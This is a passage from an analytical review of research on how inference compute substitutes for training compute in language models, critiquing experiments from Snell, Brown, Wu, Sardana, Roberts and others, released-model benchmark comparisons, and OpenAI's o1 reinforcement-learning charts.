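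But it does depend on the rate at which training compute trades for inference compute at the scale of current models. The post reprints the summary table, including the entry listing scale as having no effect on sampling when answers are hard to check, but omits the warning that the data cover few orders of magnitude. It does say that the trade eventually breaks down, and that the rule seems to hold for many tasks at around the levels of compute people use. The sampling data stop well short of those levels. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the figure for the largest AlphaCode model, and that GPT-4 took roughly 100 times as much.

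Rounding the rate matters much more when forecasters apply it over several orders of magnitude (OOM). Replacing three OOM of training compute takes 1,000 times more inference compute at a one-for-one rate, but about 22,000 times more at 1.45 OOM of inference per OOM of training. At either rate, the forecast extends the trade over three OOM of training compute, while Villalobos and Atkinson found a span of one OOM for sampling with costly checking.

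## Controlled tests on language models

Villalobos and Atkinson mostly reanalysed published results. Since 2024, several teams have run experiments on language models to compare training compute with inference compute directly. An ideal experiment would train models of many sizes with one recipe, test each model at many levels of inference compute, and measure whether the exchange rate changes with model size. Each experiment so far has done only part of this.

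Four of the controlled tests date from 2024 and are now partly out of date because they didn't use reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. In 2025 a different team followed models through pre-training, and in 2026 another team fitted formulas that each covered both training and sampling.

### A small model with many answers against a large one

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The larger model gave one answer per problem. The smaller model could generate many answers or revise earlier ones, and a trained verifier chose among them.

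To make the comparison fair, the team gave both models the same total compute over their lifetimes. Suppose the smaller model has *N* parameters, trains on *P* tokens and generates *Q* tokens in use. A model *M* times larger with the same training data takes 6*MNP* + 2*MNQ* FLOP in total. If the smaller model uses *m* times as much inference as before, its total is 6*NP* + 2*NQm*. Setting the totals equal and dividing by 2*NQ* gives

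*m* = *M* + 3(*P*/*Q*)(*M* − 1).

*R* is the ratio *Q*/*P*. When *R* is low, the model generates little text compared with what it trained on, so the compute saved in training is enough for a lot of extra inference.

A developer can use this multiplier to work out which option takes less compute in total. It can also put limits on the exchange rate, which is measured per answer. One answer from the larger model takes 14 times as much compute as one from the smaller. At *R* = 0.16, the smaller model therefore has about 18 times (258/14) as much inference compute per answer as the larger model. If the two perform equally well there, 18 times as much inference compute has replaced 14 times as much training compute, which is a rate of 1.10.

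| *R* | Multiplier *m* | Inference relative to the larger model | Exchange rate if the models tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 | 18.4 | 1.10 |
| 0.79 | 63 | 4.5 | 0.57 |
| 22 | 16 | 1.13 | 0.05 |

When the smaller model does better, it could have matched the larger one with less inference, so the rate is below the figure in the last column. When it does worse, the rate is above that figure, or no amount of inference would be enough to match the larger model.

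At low values of *R*, the smaller model generally won on easy and medium questions, so the rate for those questions is below about 1.1. On the hardest questions, extra inference compute hardly helped, and the larger model was usually better. Snell and colleagues concluded that training and inference compute are not exchangeable one for one.

The experiment compared only two models, which is too few to show a trend. It also gave the larger model no extra inference, so the results don't show whether that model would have gained more or less from sampling than the smaller one did. A test of scale independence needs that measurement most. Both models also had the same training data, and the larger one might have done better if the team had used part of the extra compute to train it on more data.

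Which questions count as hard would also change with scale. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five groups by how often the smaller model answered them correctly in 2,048 attempts, and a stronger base model would find many of the same questions easier. If the pattern held for stronger models, inference compute could replace training compute on more of a fixed test as models grew, while a test that got harder along with the models might show no change. The team also used these groups to choose the best method for each question, but left the 2,048 attempts out of the compute budgets. That is eight times the largest budget in the search experiments, 256 answers, so the results make the smaller model look somewhat more efficient than it was.

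In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. According to Sardana and colleagues, Meta trained the Llama 3 family on 15 trillion tokens, which implies training compute of about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for the smaller model and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the larger. Whether there was a trade between training and inference compute for these two models depended on the task. On two sets of mathematics questions and one of formal proofs, the smaller model always solved more problems at equal inference compute. There was no trade on these tasks because the smaller model needed less of both kinds of compute. On competitive programming, the larger model was almost always better at equal inference compute, so matching it with the smaller one would take extra inference.

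In *Inference Scaling Laws*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared two Llemma mathematics models, with 7 and 34 billion parameters. They used weighted voting, in which a separate reward model scores every solution and the answer with the highest total score wins. The smaller model needed about half as much inference compute as the larger one to reach similar accuracy.

That result leaves out the compute used for scoring. The paper's tables give the same compute for weighted voting as for plain majority voting, which doesn't use a reward model. The reward model has 34 billion parameters, so scoring a token takes nearly five times as much compute as generating it with the smaller Llemma. If the smaller model reaches the same accuracy as the larger one with half the generating compute, it produces about 2.4 times as many tokens. With scoring included, it would need about 1.5 times the larger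 model's total compute.

### Sampling curves for models of different sizes

Researchers need sampling curves for models of several sizes to find out whether the return to sampling changes with scale. Brown and colleagues also tested eight models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and two from Google's Gemma family. Sampling helped even very small models. The Pythia model with 160 million parameters solved 0.27% of a set of MATH problems with one answer per problem and 57% with 10,000, counting a problem as solved if any answer was correct.

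Plotted against the logarithm of the number of samples, the curves for models from one family seemed to have the same slope and differ only in horizontal position. When Brown and colleagues shifted the curves sideways to pass through a common point, the curves had similar shapes from that point on. The share of problems solved is then *F*(log *k* − *s*), where *k* is the number of samples, *F* is the same for the whole family and *s* depends on the model. So if one model needs 20 times as many samples as another to solve 30% of the problems, it also needs 20 times as many to solve 60%.

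The larger models did not have steeper curves, as they would have if the exponent grew with training. This is some of the best evidence that the return to sampling doesn't depend on scale. It would happen if extra training multiplied every small chance of success by the same factor, which leaves the exponent for a test's hardest problems unchanged.

The exchange rate can change even if the curves are parallel, because it also depends on the distances between them. Suppose three models each have ten times the training compute of the one before, and parameters and data grow at equal rates. The smallest needs 20 times as many samples as the middle one, which needs 5 times as many as the largest. The curves could still be parallel, but after adjusting for the smaller models' lower compute per sample, the rate would fall from 0.8 to 0.2 orders of magnitude of inference compute saved per tenfold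 increase in training compute. Brown and colleagues compared the shapes of the curves but did not fit a law to the distances.

The comparison of curve shapes is also less complete than the range of model sizes suggests. The common point is the score the best model in the family gets with a single sample, so a weak model that needs 1,000 samples to reach it can be compared only from 1,000 to 10,000 samples. For Pythia, the evidence comes from 128 MATH problems. On competitive programming, every Pythia model scored zero even with 10,000 samples, perhaps because the family's training data contained less code.

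Wu and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by asking which model size is best for a given amount of inference compute. They fine-tuned five Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on school word problems. Small models with many samples did best on small budgets. As the budget grew, the small models levelled off and larger ones overtook them. The fitted relationship was

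log₁₀ *C* = 1.19 log₁₀ *N* + 2.03,

where *C* is inference compute per question, in FLOP, and *N* is the best number of parameters. Dividing *C* by 2*N* gives the number of tokens, about 2,300 for the smallest model and 4,400 for the largest. The Llemma figures imply about 160 tokens per solution, which would make this roughly 14 and 27 solutions. So a model 29 times larger was worth sampling only about twice as many times, and the useful amount of sampling seems to change slowly with size.

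The reward model's missing compute weakens this finding considerably. If the Pythia curves leave out the compute used for scoring, as the tables do, the true compute per token is about 84 times the stated figure for the smallest model but only 3.8 times for the largest. A sample from the smallest model would then take three quarters as much compute as one from the largest, leaving little reason to use the smallest model at any compute budget.

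### Where extra inference stops helping

The span of the trade depends on how long extra inference remains useful. For voting, Wu and colleagues proved that accuracy approaches a fixed limit as the number of samples grows. With plain majority voting, the limit is the share of problems on which the correct answer is the model's most likely answer. If the most likely answer leads the runner-up by a probability gap δ, the chance that *n* votes pick something else is at most

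*A* × *e*^(−*n*δ²/2),

where *A* is the number of possible answers. When the gap is 10 percentage points, this bound falls tenfold with every 460 extra samples. When the gap is 30 points, 51 extra samples are enough. Beyond that, the only way to improve is to change the model or the way it produces solutions. The proof applies to a model of any size, but it doesn't tell us whether larger models reach their limits sooner.

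Brown and colleagues found that choosing answers by voting or with a reward model stopped improving accuracy at around 100 samples for both Llama 3 sizes. The smaller Llama produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of MATH problems with 100 samples and 98.4% with 10,000, but the accuracy of the best method of choosing an answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The useful range of sampling was about two orders of magnitude at both sizes, which is consistent with a constant span. However, the two models are less than one order of magnitude apart in training compute, and the same reward model scored the answers of both.

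The range of the trade depends on the method used, as with clustering in AlphaCode, and a better search method can extend it. Wu and colleagues developed a tree search called REBASE, which continues the most promising partial solutions. The 7-billion-parameter Llemma scored 46.8% on MATH with 32 REBASE solutions. It scored 45.5% with 256 ordinary samples, which took about seven times as much compute.

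More inference can also make answers worse. Snell and colleagues tested beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps those that the verifier rates highest. On the two easiest groups of questions, accuracy fell as the budget grew. Stronger search found more solutions that the verifier rated highly by mistake, including some with repetitive, uninformative steps and some with only one or two steps. The model also replaced correct answers with wrong ones about 38% of the time when it kept revising them. Choosing the best answer from all the revisions, instead of the last one, made up for much of this.

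Where the return to inference is negative, extra inference can't replace any training. This could make the trade change with model size on a fixed test. As models grow, more of the questions become easy for them, and a search that helped a small model may begin to harm a large one. The cause would be a weak verifier rather than scale itself.

### Overtraining up to 10,000 tokens per parameter

Sardana and colleagues tested the trade that comes from training small models for longer. They trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling throughout, so they found no point at which a small model stops learning from more data. Average scores on a wide range of tasks closely followed the loss.

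However, only the 150-million-parameter model reached 10,000 tokens per parameter. No larger model went above 1,000, and the 2.5-billion-parameter model stopped at 500.

One of their graphs groups the models by tokens per parameter and plots loss against training compute on logarithmic axes. The lines for ratios from 20 to 500 are nearly parallel. If they were exactly parallel, switching from 20 to 500 tokens per parameter at equal loss would always raise training compute by one fixed factor and shrink the model by another. The exchange rate between training and inference compute would then be the same at every scale in the data.

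"Nearly parallel" lines still leave some room for the trade to change. If one line is 10% steeper than another, which is hard to see on a graph, the gap in training compute between them changes by about 0.1 orders of magnitude (OOM) for every OOM of compute. Over four OOMs, the gap changes by a factor of about 2.5.

The team also fitted the Chinchilla law to their runs, first with only the shorter runs, then with progressively longer ones. These fits give different spans, but they can't test scale independence because the law assumes it. The table uses the same 6-to-1 cut-off as before.

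| Runs included (tokens per parameter) | α | β | Inference saved (OOM) | Extra training (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Up to 250 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Up to 500 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| All runs | 0.18 | 0.24 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The estimated span halves when the fit includes the longest runs. Sardana and colleagues likewise found that fits to ordinary runs overestimate how much extra data reduces loss. Most published fits rely on ordinary runs, so their spans may be too large.

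None of the fitted curves matched the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well. Sardana and colleagues suggest that the formula isn't flexible enough to describe both very small and larger models over such long training. If so, the shape of the curve changes with model size, and the trade between training and inference compute does too. But this model, the smallest, was also the only one trained on extreme amounts of data, so the formula may instead fail at extreme ratios of tokens to parameters for models of every size. Training a billion-parameter model on 10,000 tokens per parameter would help to separate the two explanations, but it would take 6 × 10²² FLOP, about 44 times as much as the smallest model's longest run.

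### One formula for training and sampling

These 2024 experiments studied overtraining and repeated sampling separately. In April 2026, Roberts and colleagues combined them, asking how large a model should be, how long it should train and how many answers it should generate, given a training budget and an inference budget. A smaller model can train on more data and generate more answers within the same budgets, but each answer is less likely to be right.

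Training compute for their 106 models ranged from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, in 12 steps. This range of 3.3 orders of magnitude is wide for this field. The forecasts extend to 10²⁵ FLOP, 5.6 orders of magnitude beyond the largest run.

The first of the two formulas adds one term to the Chinchilla law:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *G*/*k*^γ.

Here *L* is the average negative logarithm of pass@k, so lower is better, and *k* is the number of samples. The last term doesn't depend on *N* or *D*, so increasing the samples from 1 to 10 lowers *L* by the same amount for a model with 5 million parameters as for one with 500 billion, regardless of their training.

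This formula would give a scale-independent trade whatever data it was fitted to. Its three terms, *u*, *v* and *w*, depend on parameters (*N*), data (*D*) and samples (*k*) respectively. When developers choose the best model size for their two budgets, the exchange rate between training and inference compute is β*v*/(γ*w*). Halving all three terms leaves that ratio unchanged and shifts log *N*, log *D* and log *k* by fixed amounts. The equal-performance curves therefore have the same shape and differ only in position, apart from the requirement of at least one sample.

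The assumption can't be right for strong models, because a model that almost always succeeds at the first attempt has almost nothing to gain from more samples. On a single problem, taking ten samples instead of one lowers the negative natural logarithm of pass@k by 2.26 if each sample has a 1% chance of success, by 0.69 if the chance is 50%, and by 0.11 if it is 90%. Adding a fixed amount may be a fair approximation for a group of weak models, but it will overstate the value of sampling for much stronger ones on the same tasks.

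The second formula predicts accuracy and is more flexible. It uses the Chinchilla law to predict a model's loss on a task. It then converts that loss into the average chance of success per sample, using an S-curve, and calculates from the same loss how widely the chance varies between questions. These two numbers define a beta distribution, a standard probability distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. The formula then calculates pass@k exactly from this distribution.

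In this formula, the exponent that governs how fast failures disappear with more samples can change with training, so the return to sampling can change too. Both change only through the predicted loss, so the formula implies that two models with the same predicted loss gain equally from sampling, even if one is small and overtrained and the other is large. The five constants that link loss to success come only from models with under a billion parameters. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the predicted loss is far lower than any the team observed, so the forecast depends on extrapolating the fitted curves.

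Roberts and colleagues fitted both formulas to 85 models from the collection of Porian and colleagues, then used the formulas to predict the results of 21 overtrained models that Roberts's team had trained. The average error was 2.8% for the first formula and 8.4% for the second. Both formulas predicted somewhat better results than the models achieved, which agrees with the earlier finding that fits to ordinary runs overestimate the benefit of more data.

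The new models test whether the formulas work for overtrained models, but not whether they work for larger ones, because their sizes and training compute lie within the collection's range. Only their ratio of tokens to parameters went beyond the fitted data. The first formula predicted better even though it allows no interaction between training and sampling. This suggests that any interaction was small within this range, but even a small one could matter far beyond it.

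With 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training and 2 × 10⁹ FLOP of inference per token, the best overtrained model beat the best model chosen by the usual training rule on all eight tasks. This practical finding doesn't depend on either formula. The table gives the success rates, with model sizes in brackets.

| Task | Overtrained model | Usual training rule |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
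| Science facts with reasoning (OpenBookQA) | 1.40% (37 million) | 0.30% (901 million) |
| Science exam questions (SciQ) | 1.20% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
| Elementary science (ARC-Easy) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Everyday cause and effect | 8.1% (37 million) | 1.4% (901 million) |
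| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% (37 million) | 1.1% (901 million) |

The 37-million-parameter model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and could generate 27 samples within its inference budget. The 901-million-parameter model was trained on about 5 tokens per parameter and could generate barely more than one. Both had the same training and inference budgets, so the table shows the better way to use those fixed budgets. Measuring an exchange rate between training and inference compute would require comparing different budgets.

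Success was also very rare on several tasks. Even the overtrained models stayed under 2% on three of the eight tasks, and the models they beat stayed under 2% on five. The science questions come from multiple-choice tests, but Roberts and colleagues measured the probability that a model gives to the text of the correct answer, a much harder test than picking one of four options. At such low rates, doubling the number of samples nearly doubles the number of successes. Results from these tasks therefore provide little information about how the gains from sampling level off, and that leveling off largely determines the span.

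Fine-tuning on the science tasks raised the scores, in one case from 1.2% to 66.8%. The overtrained models stayed ahead, though the recommended amount of overtraining became somewhat smaller. Developers fine-tune nearly all the models they release, so it matters that the finding still held after fine-tuning. However, the fine-tuned models were just as small as the ones tested without it.

The settings of the training algorithm may also have caused errors. Roberts and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model size, following an untuned configuration from Porian and colleagues, who had found that some optimizer settings should vary with size. If the fixed settings suited some sizes better than others, the fitted exponents would be inaccurate, and the held-out models would share the error because they used the same settings.

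Part of the forecast at 10²⁵ FLOP follows from the fixed inference budget alone. The team set that budget at 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, enough for one sample from a model with 70 billion parameters, so any larger model would exceed it with a single sample. Even a 70-billion-parameter model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP gets about 340 tokens per parameter, 17 times the usual 20. Heavy overtraining is therefore unavoidable at that scale under this budget, whether or not the exchange rate has changed.

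The first formula goes further. As training compute grows without limit and the inference budget *I* stays fixed, the loss from too little data disappears, and the recommended model size approaches

*N* = [α*A*/(γ*G*)]^(1/(α+γ)) × (*I*/2)^(γ/(α+γ)).

Beyond some point, nearly all further training compute goes to data. This limit exists only because the benefit of extra samples never shrinks as models improve. Roberts and colleagues leave tests at larger scales to future work.

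### Following one model through training

Models of different sizes usually differ in both training compute and inference compute per token, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a single model saved at different stages of training, because they all have the same number of parameters.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, used this approach to evaluate 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open family of models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. It gave each checkpoint a chain of reasoning with a mistake in it, added the word "Wait," and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. One example comes from the 32-billion-parameter model after training on 4.8 trillion tokens. That training took about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 36,000 times as much as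 the largest run in the experiments of Roberts and colleagues.

Accuracy rose with the logarithm of training compute, and the correlation averaged 0.76 across the tasks. Checkpoints with more pre-training also needed fewer tokens at inference to solve the same number of problems. This is direct evidence that longer reasoning can replace some training in models much larger than those in the joint fits.

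In principle, the exchange rate is simple to calculate from such data. For a model of fixed size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens, and inference compute to the number of tokens generated. If ten times as many training tokens halve the reasoning tokens needed for a given score, the rate is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. If the rate is constant, each tenfold increase in training tokens cuts the reasoning tokens by the same factor, both early and late in training and in the smallest and largest models. A fall in reasoning tokens shows that the rate is above zero, but not that it is constant.

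The three sizes cover less than 0.7 orders of magnitude in parameters, so most of the variation in training compute comes from the length of training. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, so a checkpoint from the middle may perform worse than a model whose planned training ended there. That would make further training look more valuable than it is.

Some of the tasks also got harder as the models got larger. In half of the experiments, each model had to correct its own earlier mistakes, and the researchers kept only the questions that every checkpoint of that size had answered wrongly. For one set of school mathematics problems, this left 113 questions for the 7-billion-parameter model and 50 for the 32-billion-parameter model. A difference in the larger model's exchange rate could therefore come from its harder questions rather than from its size. The other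 half of the experiments used the same prepared mistakes for every model, so they are better suited to comparing models of different sizes.

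## Comparisons of released models

Companies have released language models trained with anywhere from 10²² to more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and testing organisations publish the models' scores and the number of tokens they generated. Researchers can use these figures to compare models across more than four orders of magnitude of training compute without training any themselves. The joint experiment by Roberts and colleagues covered 3.3 orders of magnitude, all below 10²⁰ FLOP.

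Released models differ in data, design and training methods as well as compute, and were released years apart. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto built scaling laws from about 100 public models in 2024 and found that model families varied widely in how efficiently they used training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives the more recent example of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had more pre-training data than any earlier model but wasn't markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. On a graph of scores against training compute, less efficient use of compute would look like a lower return to training.

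Published scores often do not control for inference compute either. Epoch AI's capabilities index, for example, takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across reasoning settings, so two models on the index may have used very different amounts of inference compute.

### A rate from one score on one benchmark

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tried to estimate the exchange rate between training and inference compute from data on released models. He wrote the analysis on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. He matched scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. He sorted the models into bands half an order of magnitude wide, from 10²² to 10²⁷ FLOP, and divided the runs on each benchmark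 into eight groups by token count. He then averaged the ten best scores in each group to get a curve of score against tokens for each band.

Models with more training compute generally scored higher at the same token count, and every curve eventually flattened. Ruiloba Portilla concluded that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. He notes that this agrees with Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 rule of thumb.

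The published gap of 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) is based on one score on one benchmark, 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached that score with 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is 14.4 times as many tokens, or 1.16 OOM. A gap of 1.4 OOM would be a factor of 25, so the published figure looks like a mistake.

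Token counts also don't measure compute directly, because larger models use more compute per token. If the number of parameters grows as the square root of training compute, a token from the smaller model takes about a third as much compute as one from the larger model. Inference compute then differs by a factor of about 4.5, and the rate is roughly 0.7. If the two groups of models were closer in size, the rate would be closer to 1.16.

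The width of the bands adds more uncertainty. Models in two half-OOM bands whose centres are 1 OOM apart can differ by 0.5 to 1.5 OOM. Even if we accept the 1.16 OOM of tokens, the rate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.3.

The models on either side of the comparison may also have had different kinds of training. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if each run covers them once, the token counts come to about 560 and 8,100 per question. An ordinary chatbot might write 560 tokens, while 8,100 is more typical of a reasoning model such as o1. Ruiloba Portilla reports that reasoning models do as well on some benchmarks as ordinary models with ten times the training compute. Part of that advantage comes from the longer answers and part from a better training recipe, so the comparison would overstate the effect of inference compute.

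### Release dates and top scores

Newer models tend to do more with the same number of tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini took 43 million tokens to reach about 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 took 5 million in December, a drop of 0.93 OOM in eight months. This is nearly as large as the gap behind the exchange rate. The models may also differ in training compute, so we can't attribute the whole drop to better methods.

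If the 10²⁴ models that reached 70% are newer than the 10²⁵ models, better methods have made up for some of the difference in training compute. If those methods are worth 0.5 OOM of training compute, the effective gap is 0.5 OOM instead of 1, and the 1.16 OOM of extra tokens implies a rate of 2.3 OOM of tokens per OOM of training compute.

Developers also overtrain more than they used to. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the ratio of a model's size to the size the Chinchilla law recommends for its training compute is multiplied by 0.58 each year. Models released two years apart therefore differ by about half an order of magnitude in relative size. Since equal-performance curves for overtraining bend, old and new models would have different exchange rates even if the curves never changed.

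Taking the ten best scores also makes a group look more capable just because it has more runs, and some groups have many more runs than others. Suppose scores within a group have a standard deviation of 10 points. The ten best of 100 runs would average about 17 points above the group's mean, while the ten best of ten would average exactly the mean.

Ruiloba Portilla calls the scarcity of data his main limitation. He says that the estimates of training compute are uncertain enough to affect the rate, that the benchmarks lean towards science and questions with checkable answers, and that he didn't include repeated sampling. He also describes the 1.4 as a snapshot and says that the data can't show whether the rate is changing.

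His data also include a comparison of smaller models. On a test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about 1 OOM more tokens than models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. This is close to the 1.16 OOM found on GPQA Diamond for the next step up in training compute. The similarity weakly supports scale independence, but the two figures come from different tests and very wide bands of training compute.

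He also estimated the gain from a tenfold increase in tokens for models released in each half-year, and found no consistent trend. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, however, the gain fell steadily. He didn't estimate the return to training over the same periods, so these figures aren't enough to determine whether the exchange rate changes.

The flattening curves don't necessarily show where individual models stop improving, because the points at different token counts come from different models. Standard tests may also end before a model stops improving. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 study, allowed 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times as many as benchmarks typically allow.

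### Two models with the same release date

Comparing models from one developer removes some of these problems. In August 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can set the models' reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and higher settings produce longer reasoning on average, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

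The table gives some of the published scores, in per cent. The scores on GPQA Diamond, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of expert-level questions) are for models without tools such as a code interpreter. SWE-bench Verified tests software repairs, MMLU tests general knowledge and HealthBench tests medical conversations.

| Test | 20b, low | 20b, high | 120b, low | 120b, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
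| AIME 2025 | 37.1 | 91.7 | 50.4 | 92.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37.4 | 60.7 | 47.9 | 62.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.8 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 80.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.2 | 10.9 | 5.2 | 14.9 |
| MMLU | 80.4 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 90.0 |
| HealthBench | 40.4 | 42.5 | 53.0 | 57.6 |

On the first four tests, the smaller model at high effort beats the larger one at low effort, so longer reasoning can replace some training. The smaller model scores slightly lower on MMLU and much lower on HealthBench. Even for the same two models, then, whether longer reasoning can replace training within these settings depends on the task.

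Ruiloba Portilla compared how much each model gained for each tenfold increase in tokens, using Artificial Analysis's results at low and high effort. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, where a model handles customer-service requests using software tools, the larger model gained less. He found that the larger model's advantage was generally greater on harder benchmarks.

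Unequal gains from extra inference don't show that the exchange rate differs between the two models, because a constant rate can also produce them. Suppose a score follows an S-curve, and its log-odds (the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rise by 1.4 per OOM of training and by 1.0 per OOM of inference. The exchange rate is then constant, with each OOM of training worth 1.4 OOMs of inference. The table shows two models that are 1 OOM apart in training compute, each before and after a tenfold increase in inference.

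| Test | Smaller model | Gain | Larger model | Gain | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1.8% to 4.7% | 2.9 points | 6.9% to 16.8% | 9.9 points | 3.4 |
| Easy | 50.0% to 73.1% | 23.1 points | 80.2% to 91.7% | 11.5 points | 0.5 |

The larger model gains more on the hard test because it has reached the steep part of the curve, and less on the easy test because it is close to the top. Ruiloba Portilla found this pattern. A real difference in the rate could also produce it, so we need to compare the returns to training as well.

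The figure of 5.15 is probably imprecise because each slope comes from only two data points, and the ratio is sensitive to error when the smaller model gains little. If the larger model gained 10.3 points and the smaller model gained 2 from the same increase in tokens, an error of up to 1.5 points in either direction in the smaller model's gain could put the ratio anywhere from 2.9 to 21.

The difference in training compute is also uncertain. Ruiloba Portilla uses Epoch AI's estimates of 4.94 × 10²⁴ and 5.49 × 10²³ FLOP, a ratio of 9. OpenAI reports 2.1 million GPU-hours for the larger model and "almost 10x fewer" for the smaller one, which is consistent with that ratio. But the larger model uses 5.13 billion parameters per token and the smaller one 3.61 billion. By the 6*ND* approximation, the estimates imply that they trained on about 160 trillion and 25 trillion tokens, while OpenAI says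 only that the dataset has "trillions of tokens". If both models trained on the same number of tokens, the ratio would be 1.4. Some of the extra GPU-hours may reflect less efficient use of the hardware, or training that the approximation doesn't cover.

Even with exact figures, two models give the exchange rate over only one interval of training compute, so they can't test scale independence.

### What each reasoning level adds

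Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) tested a larger set of models on *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 problems developed at Meta. They ran 11 models at several reasoning levels and estimated an ability score for each of the 35 combinations. The method also estimates how difficult each problem is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Unlike a percentage, the ability score has no upper limit, so a gain near the top is easier to compare with a gain lower down. Most estimates have a 95% interval of about ±0.05.

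| Model | Low | Medium | High | Gain, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.14 | 0.76 | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.60 | 1.05 | 1.21 | 0.62 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | −0.76 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.47 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.91 | −0.63 | −0.03 | 0.88 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | −0.91 | −0.81 | −0.71 | 0.20 |

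The gains don't follow a clear pattern by size. Opus gained more than Sonnet, which is presumably smaller, but GPT 5.4 Mini gained more than GPT 5.4, and Flash-Lite gained twice as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Flash-Lite had the same ability at low effort, but Flash-Lite gained more than four times as much. How developers train a model to use longer reasoning, and what they mean by "high" effort, seem to matter at least as much as its ability at low effort.

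In the GPT and Gemini pairs, the smaller model at high effort performs worse than the larger one at low effort, so at these settings extra inference compute doesn't make up for using the smaller model. But Sonnet at high effort does slightly better than Opus at medium effort.

At the top of the scale, raising GPT 5.4 Pro's reasoning effort from high to extra-high increased its ability by only 0.012, well within the margin of error. Strong models may benefit less from more inference, or the highest setting may add few useful tokens for this model.

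Patel and colleagues also found that extra inference can appear to lower performance because more answers fail at higher effort from timeouts or cut-off text. GPT 5.4's plain average score fell from 0.620 at high effort to 0.616 at extra-high, but its estimated ability rose slightly when Patel and colleagues treated the failures as missing answers. Ruiloba Portilla used plain scores, which may make some of his curves flatten too early.

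The gains per level can't be used to calculate how much inference compute substitutes for a given amount of training compute, because different models use different numbers of tokens at the same level and the training compute of most of the models is unknown.

### Reinforcement learning and the o1 charts

So far, training compute has mostly meant pre-training. Reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes successful reasoning more likely. When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME, one against RL compute and one against inference compute.

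In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a late-2025 essay, Ord pointed out that both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover about 2 orders of magnitude (OOM). Accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more RL. Ord concluded that RL needs twice as many OOM to produce the same gain, so matching 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more RL. The exchange rate is therefore about 0.5 OOM of inference per OOM of RL compute.

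The ratio of the gains is about one half on either scale. In percentage points, the gains per order of magnitude are 16.5 and 30, a ratio of 0.55. In log-odds, which allow for flattening near 0% and 100%, they are 0.69 and 1.39, a ratio of 0.49.

Ord checked the result against later models. A graph from the launch of OpenAI's o3 shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL compute, with o1 covering the first three and o3 the last. The average gain of 15.5 points per order of magnitude is close to the original slope. In another graph, o3 matches o1's performance with about a third of the tokens, after about ten times more RL. This again gives a rate of about 0.5 orders of magnitude of inference per order of magnitude of RL, and measures it more directly because it compares token counts at equal performance.

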